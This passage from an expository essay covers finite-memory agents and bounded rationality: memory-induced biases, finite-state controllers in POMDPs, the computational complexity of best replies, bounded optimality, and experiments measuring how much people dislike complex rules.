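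Limited memory can also make an agent overconfident after a little evidence and underconfident after a lot. In the five-state coin example, two heads in a row take the agent from the middle to state 5, where its long-run accuracy justifies odds of about 5 to 1, although the exact odds are only 2.25 to 1. After 20 heads in a row, the exact odds are more than 3,000 to 1, but the agent is still at 5 to 1.

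Wilson compares the second of these patterns with a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies on it and both groups became more convinced of their original view. The model fits this experiment only loosely, because people who read a few studies in one sitting can remember far more than four states can hold. The fit is better if the states represent degrees of conviction and people in the laboratory follow a habit that serves them well over years of weak evidence.

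### When the world can change

Both learning models assume that the truth stays fixed. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the general model of an agent that can't see its situation, the situation can change. The world is always in one of finitely many situations. In each round the agent acts, and its reward depends on the action and the situation. The world then moves to its next situation, with probabilities that depend on the same two things, and the agent receives a signal. The agent doesn't observe the reward.

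A finite-state machine that acts in such a problem, with the signals as its observations, is called a finite-state controller.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman studied a problem of this kind in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can* (2012). Their review, *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013), gives an example in which times are either good or bad and change with probability 0.001 per round. A safe action always yields 0, while a risky one yields 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Only the risky action produces a signal. The four possible signals have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times, and the same probabilities in reverse order in bad times.

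The machine takes the safe action in state 0 and the risky action in every other state. It moves up one state after the most encouraging signal, moves down one after the most discouraging, and stays in the same state after the other two. From state 0 it moves to state 1 with a fixed probability, so that the agent can check whether conditions have improved.

With two states, the effect of the exploration probability p is easy to calculate if changes are very rare. In good times the machine gives up after a discouraging signal, which comes with probability 0.1, so it takes the risk in p/(p + 0.1) of the rounds. In bad times it does so in p/(p + 0.4). Its average payoff is half the difference, which is highest at p = 0.2, where it is 1/6. The same calculation for larger machines of this design gives:

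| States | Best probability of exploring | Average payoff if changes are very rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.441 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.498 |

Even an agent that always knew the situation could average only 0.5, because conditions are good only half the time. In simulations by Halpern and colleagues that used the actual rate of change, agents with two states averaged more than 0.15 and agents with five averaged more than 0.4.

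The ten-state machine would explore about once in 1,700 rounds, but conditions change every 1,000 rounds on average, so it would miss many good spells entirely. Halpern and colleagues prove that their machines approach the full 0.5 as the number of states grows, if changes become rare enough relative to both the number of states and the rate of exploring.

An agent also has much less reason to cling to a belief when the world changes. In the top state, it has to notice fairly quickly when times turn bad, so this machine responds to discouraging signals there as readily as in any other state. Its habits are instead to repeat its last action most of the time, experiment occasionally, and rely on a few recent signals. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model that best predicted people's choices in a forecasting contest had the same three features.

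### How close can finite memory come?

In these examples, a large enough machine can get as close to the ideal payoff as desired. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) proved in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that this holds for every POMDP with a long-run average reward objective. For any margin ε > 0, some finite-state controller comes within ε of the best that any policy can achieve.

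This is hard to prove because an ideal agent tracks the exact probability of every hidden situation, and those probabilities may take infinitely many values. A finite machine has to store less detail, and an example in the paper shows that the choice of what to store matters. In the example, the world alternates between two situations, and the agent gets no useful signals. It knows only that the first situation held at the start with probability 1/4. A different action is correct in each situation. The correct action is worth 1 and the other is worth 0.

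An agent that remembers only which situations are possible always remembers "both", so it repeats one action and averages 1/2. An agent with two states can alternate between the two actions, starting with the one for the second situation, and average 3/4. A third state would not raise the average. The controller in the general proof also remembers which situations are possible now, but it does so separately for each group of starting situations. There are only finitely many such records. At regular intervals, the controller uses its current record to choose which part of a nearly ideal plan to follow next.

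Remembering only the last few rounds isn't always enough. In another of their examples, an initial signal tells the agent which of two systems it has entered. The systems need different actions but can produce identical observations for any number of rounds afterward. A controller can store the first signal in one bit, and the best possible average is 5/6. A policy that looks back only a fixed number of rounds eventually loses the signal and can't average more than 1/2.

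The theorem doesn't give the number of states needed for a given margin, and no program can calculate it for every problem. The theorem also depends on the agent's goal. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast long-run averages with goals that depend only on which events keep happening forever. For some of these goals, a policy with unlimited memory succeeds with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0.

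A simple case shows how finite memory can fail. Suppose an agent must ring a bell infinitely often. After each ring, the bell has to reset, which it does with probability 1/2 in each quiet round. The agent can't tell whether the bell has reset, and ringing it too early breaks it for good. An agent that waits 10 rounds, then 11, then 12 and so on has less than a 0.2% chance of ever breaking it. By the repetition argument, a deterministic finite machine can't keep lengthening its waits, so each ring has at least some fixed chance of breaking the bell, and over infinitely many rings the bell is certain to break. If the agent cared instead about the average number of successful rings per round, unlimited memory would not help here, because ever longer waits bring that average down to zero.

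### Is memory really the cause?

Similar biases can arise without any shortage of memory. Wilson mentions a model by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag in which people misread new evidence in the light of what they already believe. Rabin and Schrag assume this confirmation bias, whereas Wilson derives it from an agent that weighs evidence as well as its memory allows. Explaining the bias by limited memory therefore requires fewer assumptions, though this doesn't show that the explanation is true of people.

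Inattention is a stronger rival explanation, because it can also make biased behavior optimal. In their review, Halpern and colleagues assume that each signal takes a little effort to absorb. Suppose a correct guess about the coin is worth 1, following each toss reduces the payoff by 0.02, and the agent fixes the number of tosses in advance. It does best to watch the first three and ignore the rest, so its guess depends only on its first impressions, however much it can remember.

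Even among memory limits, more than one could explain confirmation bias. Jehiel and Steiner (2021) let an agent receive as many signals as it wants but keep only a few of them when it decides. The best way to select which signals to keep also produces confirmation bias, and it gives too much weight to rare events. So we can't infer from the biases alone which limit produced them.

Another problem for the memory account is that even a small memory can make errors rare. By Hellman and Cover's formula, 13 states, which take only four bits, are enough to identify the 60/40 coin with an error below 1%. Even if the coins land heads 51% and 49% of the time, 116 states, or seven bits, are enough to keep the error below 1%. People can store more than that. The models explain large biases only if people use very few states for any one question, perhaps because keeping track of more is tiring.

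Giving people a record that updates itself would test this. If the bias comes from difficulty keeping track, it should shrink. If people misread each signal as it arrives, or don't bother to take it in, the record should help much less unless it also interprets the signals for them. The experiments in *Complexity and Procedural Choice* studied choices between uncertain options, not confirmation bias. Most people in them used simple rules until a computer tracked past events for them, and then switched to the more complex optimal rules.

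## Can an agent find the best plan it is able to carry out?

An agent usually cannot, by itself, find the best plan it is able to carry out, and in some problems no program could. An agent with n states can carry out only finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them earns the most, but it still has to be found. Salant found the best small machines for choosing from a list by proving theorems, which is far beyond what a machine with four states can do.

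The obvious method is to test every machine. A machine has to assign one of a actions to each of its n states, and one of n next states to each combination of a state and one of o observations. From a fixed starting state, this gives

a^n · n^(n·o) machines.

| States (two actions, two observations) | Machines | Time to test them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | Less than a hundredth of a second |
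| 4 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.6 days |
| 7 | 8.7 × 10^13 | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.2 billion years |

Many of these machines carry out the same policy. Renaming the states doesn't change the policy, and some machines have states that they can never enter or that do the same job as another state. The five-state machines carry out only about 3.8 million different policies. Even without the duplicates, the ten-state search would take roughly a thousand years. A five-state agent couldn't run even the five-minute search, because keeping its place in the list takes 29 bits of memory and the agent has less than three.

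A problem can be easy even when the list of possible machines is long. In the waiting game, a counter is the best machine for every n, so nobody has to test the machines on the list. We therefore need to know which problems have a shortcut like this.

### Finding the best reply to an opponent

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case.

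The best reply to one known machine in an endless game is easy to compute. Each of the player's actions moves the opponent's machine from one state to another and earns a payoff. Chen explains that the best reply earns the average payoff of the best cycle the player can reach in the opponent's machine, meaning the one with the highest average. The player steers the machine into that cycle and keeps it there. A machine with 1,000 states and two actions has 2,000 transitions, and a standard algorithm finds the best cycle in a few million steps.

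When an agent faces several opponents, its planning problem has a separate state for each combination of their states. Thirty opponents with two states each have 2^30 combinations, more than a billion. Gilboa (1988) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* that a fast method can find the best plan if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is "difficult" otherwise.

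Not knowing which machine the opponent uses has a similar effect. The player needs one plan that does well on average against all the candidates, so it has to keep track of the state each of them would be in. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) showed that it is then difficult to find a best reply, or even to check whether a given reply is the best. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of candidates is fixed in advance, for example because the opponent can't have more than a certain number of states. But a limit of ten states still allows about 10^23 candidates, so finding a best reply can still be impractical.

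In 1992 Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding the best reply to a single known machine becomes NP-hard if the reply may have only a given number of states. Without this limit, the player can use a separate state for every stage of the best loop. The limit makes the plan simpler to run, but the player then has to work out which stages can share a state, and each choice affects the others. There are about 749 billion ways to sort 20 stages into five groups.

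If the opponent is a Turing machine, there may be no best reply that any program can carry out. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) identifies the games in which this can happen. One is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. Suppose the opponent cooperates at first but tests the player in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which are too rare to affect the long-run average. In the kth of these rounds, the player must choose an action, C or D, that program number k does not print when given the number k. The opponent runs these programs in the background and defects forever if one ever prints the action the player chose in the corresponding round.

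Correct answers exist, and a player who gave them all could average 4 by defecting in the other rounds. But if a program chooses the player's answers, that program is on the opponent's list. When the opponent reaches that program's number, the program prints the same answer that the player gives. So the opponent eventually catches every player that a program controls, and that player averages at most 1.

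### Searching for a plan in the dark

Finding the best plan is also hard for an agent acting alone if it can't fully see its situation. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) cites Littman's 1994 result that it is NP-hard to find the best deterministic rule that responds only to the latest observation.

An even simpler agent observes nothing, remembers nothing and chooses its action with the same probabilities in every round. If this agent can't randomise, it can only repeat one action forever, so it is easy to test each action and pick the best. If it can randomise, finding the best probabilities is NP-hard.

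An agent that moves around the corners of a cube illustrates their proof. In each round it picks a corner at random and goes there, and it pays a fine of 1 if that corner is the one it was already on or is joined to it by an edge. If it picks all eight corners equally often, it pays half the time. If it picks only four corners, no two of which are joined by an edge, and picks those equally often, it pays a quarter of the time, which is the best it can do.

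On any such map, the lowest possible average fine is 1 divided by the size of the largest set of places in which no two are joined. Anyone who could always find the best probabilities could therefore find the size of this set. Finding that size is NP-hard, even when every place has exactly three neighbours. A map with 100 places has about 10^30 sets to consider.

The search is hard here only because the agent has no memory. One bit of memory would make the problem trivial, because the agent could alternate between two corners that aren't joined and incur no penalty after its first move.

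Randomising can make even a proposed solution hard to check. We can calculate a deterministic machine's payoff by solving linear equations. But Vlassis and colleagues show that deciding whether any choice of probabilities lets a randomised machine meet a given target can require deciding whether a sum of square roots is below some whole number. No one has found a fast method that always works for this, because the sum can be extremely close to the whole number.

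Some special cases are easier. Vlassis and colleagues describe one in which repeating a single action is always best. *Stochastic Control via Entropy Compression* (2016) gives a condition under which an agent that randomises and responds only to its current observation can reach a target quickly.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the general problem is undecidable if neither the agent's memory nor the length of the task has a limit. A long sequence of actions can encode a whole computation, and we can design a world that gives a high reward only if the computation is correct and halts. A program that always found the best policy would then solve the halting problem. If the agent must be a deterministic machine with n states, there are finitely many machines, and we can in principle test them all. Limiting memory therefore makes this problem solvable, although it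 made replying to an opponent harder.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent that can't find the best plan can settle for a rule of thumb or a partial search. But then it has to choose which rule or search to use, with the same limited time and memory. Armstrong speaks of a "policy finding policy", and the agent would need another policy to find that one.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after taking the cost of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss what this would mean for a chess program with a time limit for each move. The program should examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could find in that time. But identifying these positions is often harder than choosing the move, and it must be done within the same time limit.

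Barton Lipman's 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* models this regress mathematically and gives conditions under which it reaches a point where deliberating at a still higher level would change nothing.

For a finite-state machine, the regress ends for a simpler reason. The machine searches using its own states, so the list of n-state machines already includes machines that compare plans before carrying one out, and machines that first compare ways of comparing plans. The best machine on the list therefore searches only as much as is worthwhile. But the agent can't use this fact to choose its machine, because it already is one of the machines on the list.

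An agent can also stop searching when it knows it has little left to gain. In the example with good and bad times, the five-state machine's payoff is within 0.059 per round of the upper limit if changes are very rare. If searching for a better machine would reduce the agent's payoff by more than that, it can stop without asking whether it has searched in the best way. This works only if the agent has an upper limit to compare with and knows roughly how much the search would reduce its payoff.

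### Judging programs instead of single decisions

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian proposed to judge an agent by its program as a whole and not by each decision it makes. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run does better on average in the environments it may face. In symbols, the program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that machine M can run,

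where E is a set of possible environments with their probabilities, and V is the average utility of running program l on machine M in those environments. The best feasible policy of an n-state agent fits this definition if M is a machine with n states. Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem on cooperation as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on space instead of speed.

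Their main concern is that a program must produce the right answer in time. A chess program could search every line of play to the end and choose a perfect move, but it would run out of time and lose. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of those programs would score best against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, but nobody knows which one.

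Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program for a much simpler task, sorting mail. Letters arrive at unpredictable times, and a machine has to scan the address on each one and send the letter to a bin before the next arrives. It has several neural networks for reading addresses, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

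We can see why a list can help by using numbers from another of their examples. One rule needs five seconds and is right 50% of the time, and another needs seven seconds and is right 70% of the time. A quick rule needs two seconds and is right 20% of the time. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The last column shows what would happen if the quick rule were right 30% of the time.

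| Program | Average success, quick rule right 20% of the time | Average success, quick rule right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-second rule only | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Five-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Seven-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Two-second, then five-second | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Two-second, then seven-second | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The most accurate rule often doesn't finish, so it isn't the best one to use alone. Running the quick rule first gives the machine an answer to use if the accurate rule doesn't finish, but it also delays the better answer. With the original numbers these two effects cancel out, but with a slightly better quick rule, running both is worthwhile.

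In a simulation with 40 networks, the best list performed about 7% better than the best single network when about six letters arrived per minute, with no extra computing power. At least one best list always runs from the least accurate network to the most accurate, so the search can be limited to 2^40 lists, about a trillion. An algorithm that builds up the best list one network at a time needs only about a million steps. But the result is optimal only among lists of the given networks, and a completely different program might do better on the same machine.

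Because strict bounded optimality is hard to establish, Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program running on a machine k times as fast does at least as well as any other program running on the original machine. They also allow k times the memory instead of k times the speed. The guarantee is weak if k is enormous.

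With the weaker standard, an agent doesn't need to decide in advance how long to think. Suppose it has a good program for each time limit of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, runs them in order, and keeps the best answer. If the deadline turns out to be seven seconds, an agent that knew this could have run the best seven-second program. The first agent's eight-second program is at least as good, but the agent needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds to finish it. A machine four times as fast finishes in 3.75 seconds, and the same speedup is enough for any deadline. A faster computer therefore resolves one part of the regress, but someone still has to find the good program for each time limit.

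### When computation has a price

A model can lower an agent's payoff as it uses more computation, instead of setting a fixed limit. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let players choose Turing machines, and each player's payoff depends on their actions and on how much computation the machines use. Computation can be measured by time, memory, random coin tosses or program size.

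In their opening example, a person sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the person should work out the answer. If it costs more than a dollar, the person should decline. Yet for every number, there is a tiny program that prints the correct answer without any calculation, though it is useless to someone who doesn't know which program it is. The person should therefore choose the program that does best on average over the numbers that may come up.

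Charging for computation also makes information valuable when it shortens a search. Halpern and Pass imagine a safe that contains a secret worth $1,000,000 and has a combination of 40 binary digits. If each attempt costs a tenth of a cent, finding the combination by trial and error would take about 550 billion attempts on average and cost $550 million, so the safe isn't worth opening. Someone who learns the first 20 digits needs only about 524,000 attempts on average, which cost $524. Those digits are therefore worth more than $999,000, even though they reveal nothing about the secret itself.

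*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) defines the value of such information as the increase in the highest payoff that the available machines can reach or approach. The definition must include payoffs that machines only approach because there may be no best machine, as in the waiting games.

A game can lose all its equilibria when players' payoffs are reduced for the computation they use. Suppose two players play rock-paper-scissors once, and the reduction is larger for a program that randomises than for one that always plays the same action. Against any opponent, some fixed action does at least as well as randomising before the reduction, and therefore better after it. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed actions, at least one could win by switching.

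The equilibrium also disappears if the first 10,000 steps don't reduce a player's payoff and the players have only fair coins. T tosses have 2^T equally likely results, which can't be divided into three equal groups. The players can get very close to equal chances by tossing twice, playing rock, paper or scissors after three of the four results, and repeating the process after the fourth. The chance of making 10,000 tosses without producing a choice is about 1 in 10^3010. Neither player could then gain more than a minute amount by switching strategies, and Halpern and Pass think such a near-equilibrium can still be a useful guide. They also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if the players choose from a finite list of deterministic machines and can randomise over it without reducing their payoffs, provided that the game is computable and each player has only finitely many possible types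 of private information.

Subtracting a penalty for memory from an agent's payoff explains cooperation more simply than Neyman's equilibria do. In the prisoner's dilemma that Halpern and Pass use, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 in that round. An agent needs memory to count the rounds, but tit-for-tat needs none in their model because the machine receives the opponent's last action as an input. If the game lasts 100 rounds and each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, the gain is worth only about 0.00005 at the start. Any larger penalty for memory makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

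None of this stops the regress, because Halpern and Pass leave out the work of finding the best machine and assume that the players know from experience which one it is. Halpern and colleagues add that in practice an agent won't know how long a program will take on a given input. Halpern says there is probably no fast method for finding an equilibrium, even in ordinary games where computation doesn't affect payoffs. Halpern and Pass suggest giving each player a few machines that it understands, one of which "thinks" and may add new machines to the list. At every moment, a player could then make the best choice from its current list, which might be to keep thinking. They present this as work in progress.

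### Is a standard any use if nobody can apply it?

The obvious objection to bounded optimality is that the definition doesn't help an agent decide what to do next. By this standard, a chess program should be the best program for its computer, but neither the program nor anyone else can identify which program that is.

Russell and Subramanian intend the definition for the agent's designer. In their account, the utility function belongs to the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. The designer can also run a search that the agent can't. Testing all 312,500,000 five-state machines takes five minutes, and the designer has to do it only once, however many copies of the best machine are used.

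But designers have limits too. An NP-hard problem is just as hard for them, and an undecidable problem remains undecidable whatever resources they have. Giving the search to a designer with more resources therefore restarts the regress, because we must then ask how the designer should search.

I think the standard is still useful, because designers can compare two programs without knowing the best one. They can run both on the same machine in a fair sample of environments and keep the one that does better. Under bounded optimality, they compare how whole programs perform when thinking takes time, so a program that finds perfect chess moves too late is worse than one that finds decent moves in time. The better program may be messy. Russell and Subramanian mention Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department choosing how to select PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure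 "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of environments. If designers test programs in a single environment that they know completely, the winner may have the right actions built in, like the tiny program that prints the answer for one number, and would then fail in any other environment.

The designer of a game can benefit when better plans are hard to find. Halpern and Pass consider a designer who publishes a recommended strategy that players can use without effort. If finding and implementing a better strategy takes more effort than the gain is worth, a player will follow the recommendation, even though it isn't strictly the best reply. They apply this reasoning to cryptographic protocols.

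Bounded optimality is a much less useful standard for an agent that has to improve its own program. Russell and Subramanian expect that such an agent, if it is too small, will never settle on one best program and will have to plan for the near future, rewriting its program as it becomes obsolete. They leave open how to define bounded optimality for such an agent.

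## Do people prefer plans that need few states?

Most people will pay to avoid following a rule with many states, and many give up earnings to use a simpler one. But the number of states is only part of what makes a rule unpleasant to follow. A dislike of effort explains the experimental results better than a fixed limit on memory does.

### The price of a state

In *What Makes a Rule Complex?* (2020), Ryan Oprea measured the cost of states in dollars by asking 275 people, mostly undergraduates, to carry out small machines by hand. A typical rule was to type x until the letter a appeared, and y from then on. Subjects typed twenty letters, seeing a random letter after each one. Each subject followed 14 rules. At the end, the computer picked one of these tasks and paid $4 if every letter was correct.

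Oprea then asked subjects how much each rule would have to pay for them to do it again for ten more rounds of twenty letters, instead of typing the same letter every time for $2. Suppose a subject asked for at least $2.90. The computer drew an amount between $2 and $6. If the amount was $2.90 or more, she did the harder rule for that amount. If it was less, she typed the same letter for $2. Since her answer didn't affect how much the harder rule paid, she had no reason to exaggerate. Her price for avoiding the rule is the 90 cents above $2.

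Some of the rules have the same structure as strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, with random letters in place of the opponent's actions.

| Rule | States | Average price | Tasks with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2 | $0.69 | 1% |
| Grim trigger that waits one more round before it switches | 3 | $0.78 | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 | 8% |
| Switch between x and y at every a | 2 | $1.00 | 17% |
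| Switch to y after three b's, and start over after an a | 4 | $1.23 | 7% |
| Four states that each need a different response | 4 | $1.73 | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat, written out twice in a row | 4 (2 would do) | $1.79 | 9% |

Across all the rules, an extra state added about 24 cents to the price. Oprea also counted extra transitions, which are instructions about which state comes next beyond the one that every state needs. Grim trigger has three instructions for its two states (stay in state 1 after cooperation, leave it after a defection, and stay in state 2 whatever happens), so it has one extra transition. Tit-for-tat has four instructions, so it has two. Each extra transition added about 12 cents. Rules that end in a state the machine never leaves were cheaper by roughly the price of a state. Grim trigger therefore cost less than tit-for-tat, though both have two states, because a subject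 who reaches its second state can ignore what happens next.

Subjects were paying mostly to avoid the work of following the rules, not because they feared making mistakes. The typical subject made at most one mistake in the 14 tasks, and subjects who did this well still put average prices of 48 cents to $1.33 on avoiding the rules.

### What the number of states leaves out

The rule that counts three b's cost 50 cents less than the other four-state rule with the same number of transitions. Oprea attributes this to people keeping a running count in their heads instead of treating each number as a separate set of instructions. An agent in a waiting game uses all its states for counting, so those states may cost a person much less than 24 cents each.

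The last rule in the table is a more serious problem for the theory. It prescribes exactly the same letters as tit-for-tat, so the policy needs only two states. But the instructions went through the cycle twice, and subjects wanted 79 cents more to follow them. They based their price on the description they were given, whereas the theory of automata assumes that an agent uses the smallest machine that can carry out the policy.

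Practice reduced the price as well. Among subjects who had made almost no mistakes at the start, ten rounds with one of the two most expensive rules lowered its price by about 48 cents, equivalent to the price of two states. When Oprea changed the letters but kept the rule's structure, only about half of that reduction remained.

Remembering past events seems to have been a small part of the burden. Prices were about the same for subjects who could see every earlier letter on the screen and those who could see only the latest. Even with the full list, a subject still has to work out which state the rule is in. Prices were about 30 cents higher when subjects had to do the whole exercise mentally, by predicting the twentieth letter from a list of events.

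People also differed a good deal. Just under 10% would not pay to avoid any of the rules. The number of states explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for each subject's average price and the other features of the rules.

I would not extend these prices to much larger machines. Oprea does so for Salant's procedure for finding the best item on a list, and gets about $10 for a list of 40 options, or nearly $80 if transitions count too. But no rule in the experiment had more than four states, and no subject could name a price above $4. Each extra state also seems to add less to the price. With transitions held at two, the third state added 29 cents and the fourth added 18. Remembering the best item so far is also closer to keeping a count than to following 39 different instructions. Oprea presents the calculation as an illustration and calls for experiments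 designed to test it.

### Giving up earnings for a simpler procedure

*Complexity and Procedural Choice* tested what people do when they can choose their own procedure, which a stated price doesn't show. It used a game with two options. Whichever option a player tries first pays 65 points every time. The other also pays a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100, and she has to try it to find out which. After each round, the game ends with probability 1/10.

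The best plan is to try the second option in round two, keep it if it pays 65 or 100, and otherwise go back to the first for the rest of the game. Sixty people played 20 such games without help. For another sixty, the screen showed the payoff of each option they had tried, so they did not have to keep track themselves.

| Procedure | States | Expected points per game | Share without help | Share with tracking |
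|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the other option, then keep the better one | 3 or 4 | 735.5 | 35% | 72% |
| Stay with the first option | 1 or 2 | 650 | 18% | 12% |
| Choose more or less at random | 1 | 605 | 42% | 3% |

Without help, about six in ten players gave up earnings by using one of the two simpler procedures. On average, players got about 40% of the extra earnings that the best plan yields over random choice. Confusion explains only part of this. Among those who made at most one error in a quiz on the instructions, half played optimally without help and 85% did with it.

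The best evidence that people prefer plans with fewer states is that many players drop a state when doing so doesn't reduce their earnings. A player who starts each game with a randomly chosen option needs a fourth state to remember which one it was. Always starting with the same option avoids the extra state and earns just as much. Players are unlikely to do this so consistently by accident. Among optimal players who had done well in the quiz, 75% of those without help always started with the same option, compared with 21% of those with tracking.

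Another 61 people had the tracking for ten games and then lost it. After the change, 38% of them switched to a procedure with fewer states, compared with 7% of the players who kept the tracking.

The random players are harder to explain by counting states, because always choosing the same option also takes one state and earns 45 points more. Banovetz and Oprea suggest that choosing at random was slightly easier. The screen showed the options with new letters and in random positions every round, so a player had to check the letters' alphabetical order to find the same option again. This is plausible, but it means that players chose between two one-state machines based on the effort of reading the screen.

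### Strategies in repeated games

Cooperation also becomes less common when it needs more states. In *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, Jones (2014) raised the number needed in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by making the cooperative action depend on a changing state of the game. Players became less likely to use a cooperative strategy and more likely to use a simpler selfish one. Cooperation also fell when the defecting action depended on the state instead, because a player who relies on punishment has to know how to defect. Players with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate.

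Cooperation is still possible with an extra state. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) found that subjects in another prisoner's dilemma with two states of the world readily took account of both the current state and recent play.

In ordinary repeated games, most people seem to use very small machines. Oprea cites a 2018 review by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, in which always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together make up more than 70% of strategies in most studies. None of the three needs more than two states. We would expect this if people disliked states, but there are at least two other explanations.

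The first is that larger machines may do no better than small ones. Against an opponent who always defects, no machine, however large, does better than one that always defects. Against grim trigger, in a game with no known end and a good chance of another round, a player can do no better than cooperate. Even people who could easily manage 20 states would have little reason to use them.

Researchers often infer strategies from play, but short games may not show enough play to tell strategies apart. For example, a machine that plays grim trigger but also defects after ten rounds of mutual cooperation needs 11 states. If its opponent keeps cooperating, its play matches grim trigger's until round 11. When each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another, about 0.1% of games reach round 11. With a 75% chance, about 6% do, and with a 95% chance, about 60% do.

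Asking people for their whole strategy avoids this problem if the method lets them express it. Dal Bó and Fréchette had subjects design strategies that respond only to the previous round. In another treatment, subjects chose from a list that included more complex strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette again found tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect. In a 2019 paper, they also varied the payoffs and the chance of another round. According to Oprea, people were more likely to abandon always defect when either change made cooperation more valuable.

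In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Romero and Rosokha (2017) gave subjects more freedom by letting them write "if this, then that" rules that could look back any number of rounds. The longest rule that matched recent play determined the next action. Once subjects had some practice, the computer locked their strategies and played them automatically. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted 20 rounds on average.

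Most of the resulting strategies behaved much like tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. But a significant proportion contained a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation, as the 11-state machine does. Such rules rarely took effect, yet they can explain why cooperation fell from the beginning to the end of a game. In Romero and Rosokha's simulations, the rules lowered cooperation but could leave the standard estimates of people's strategies unchanged. A finding that most people play two-state strategies may therefore be partly due to the estimation method.

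The automatic play complicates the comparison in the other direction, because people no longer have to keep track of anything once the computer runs their strategy, much like the players who had tracking in the game with two options. So the longer rules show what people want to do when the computer keeps track for them. They might not follow the same rules if they had to count the rounds themselves.

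### A limit or a cost?

People can run machines with more than two states, and they do so when larger machines pay much better. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied games in which the computer sometimes changed a player's intended action. In such games, two tit-for-tat players punish each other for accidents. The more successful strategies let a first defection pass, which takes at least one more state. Oprea reports that a majority of subjects in these noisy games used strategies more complex than tit-for-tat, but few did when there was no noise.

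Oprea's subjects carried out four-state rules with few mistakes, but then paid to avoid those rules. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, one group of players had to memorise letters between rounds. This group took nearly twice as long to make each decision, but used almost the same mix of procedures as the players without this task. If players had chosen small procedures because their memory was full, the extra load should have pushed more of them towards the smallest.

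Some failures do look like a lack of ability. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played against robots, and some cooperated again after defecting, which is hard to explain as part of a sensible plan. Cognitive ability predicted how often people made such errors. But an inattentive player can make the same mistakes, so these errors don't establish a limit on states either.

An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to raise both the number of states a rule needs and the pay for carrying it out. Subjects might carry out rules with 4, 8, 16 and 32 states for $5, $50 or $500, without notes and with equal practice. If extra states only take more effort, more people should succeed at each size as the pay rises. If there is a hard limit, success should stay low beyond some size, whatever the pay. The rules must not reduce to counting, since almost anyone can count to a hundred and,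 in that sense, run a machine with a hundred states.

The answer matters for the theorems on cooperation, because Neyman's equilibria depend on players being unable to keep track of the last round, however much they would gain by defecting in it. Players who merely dislike keeping track will do it if the gain is large enough.
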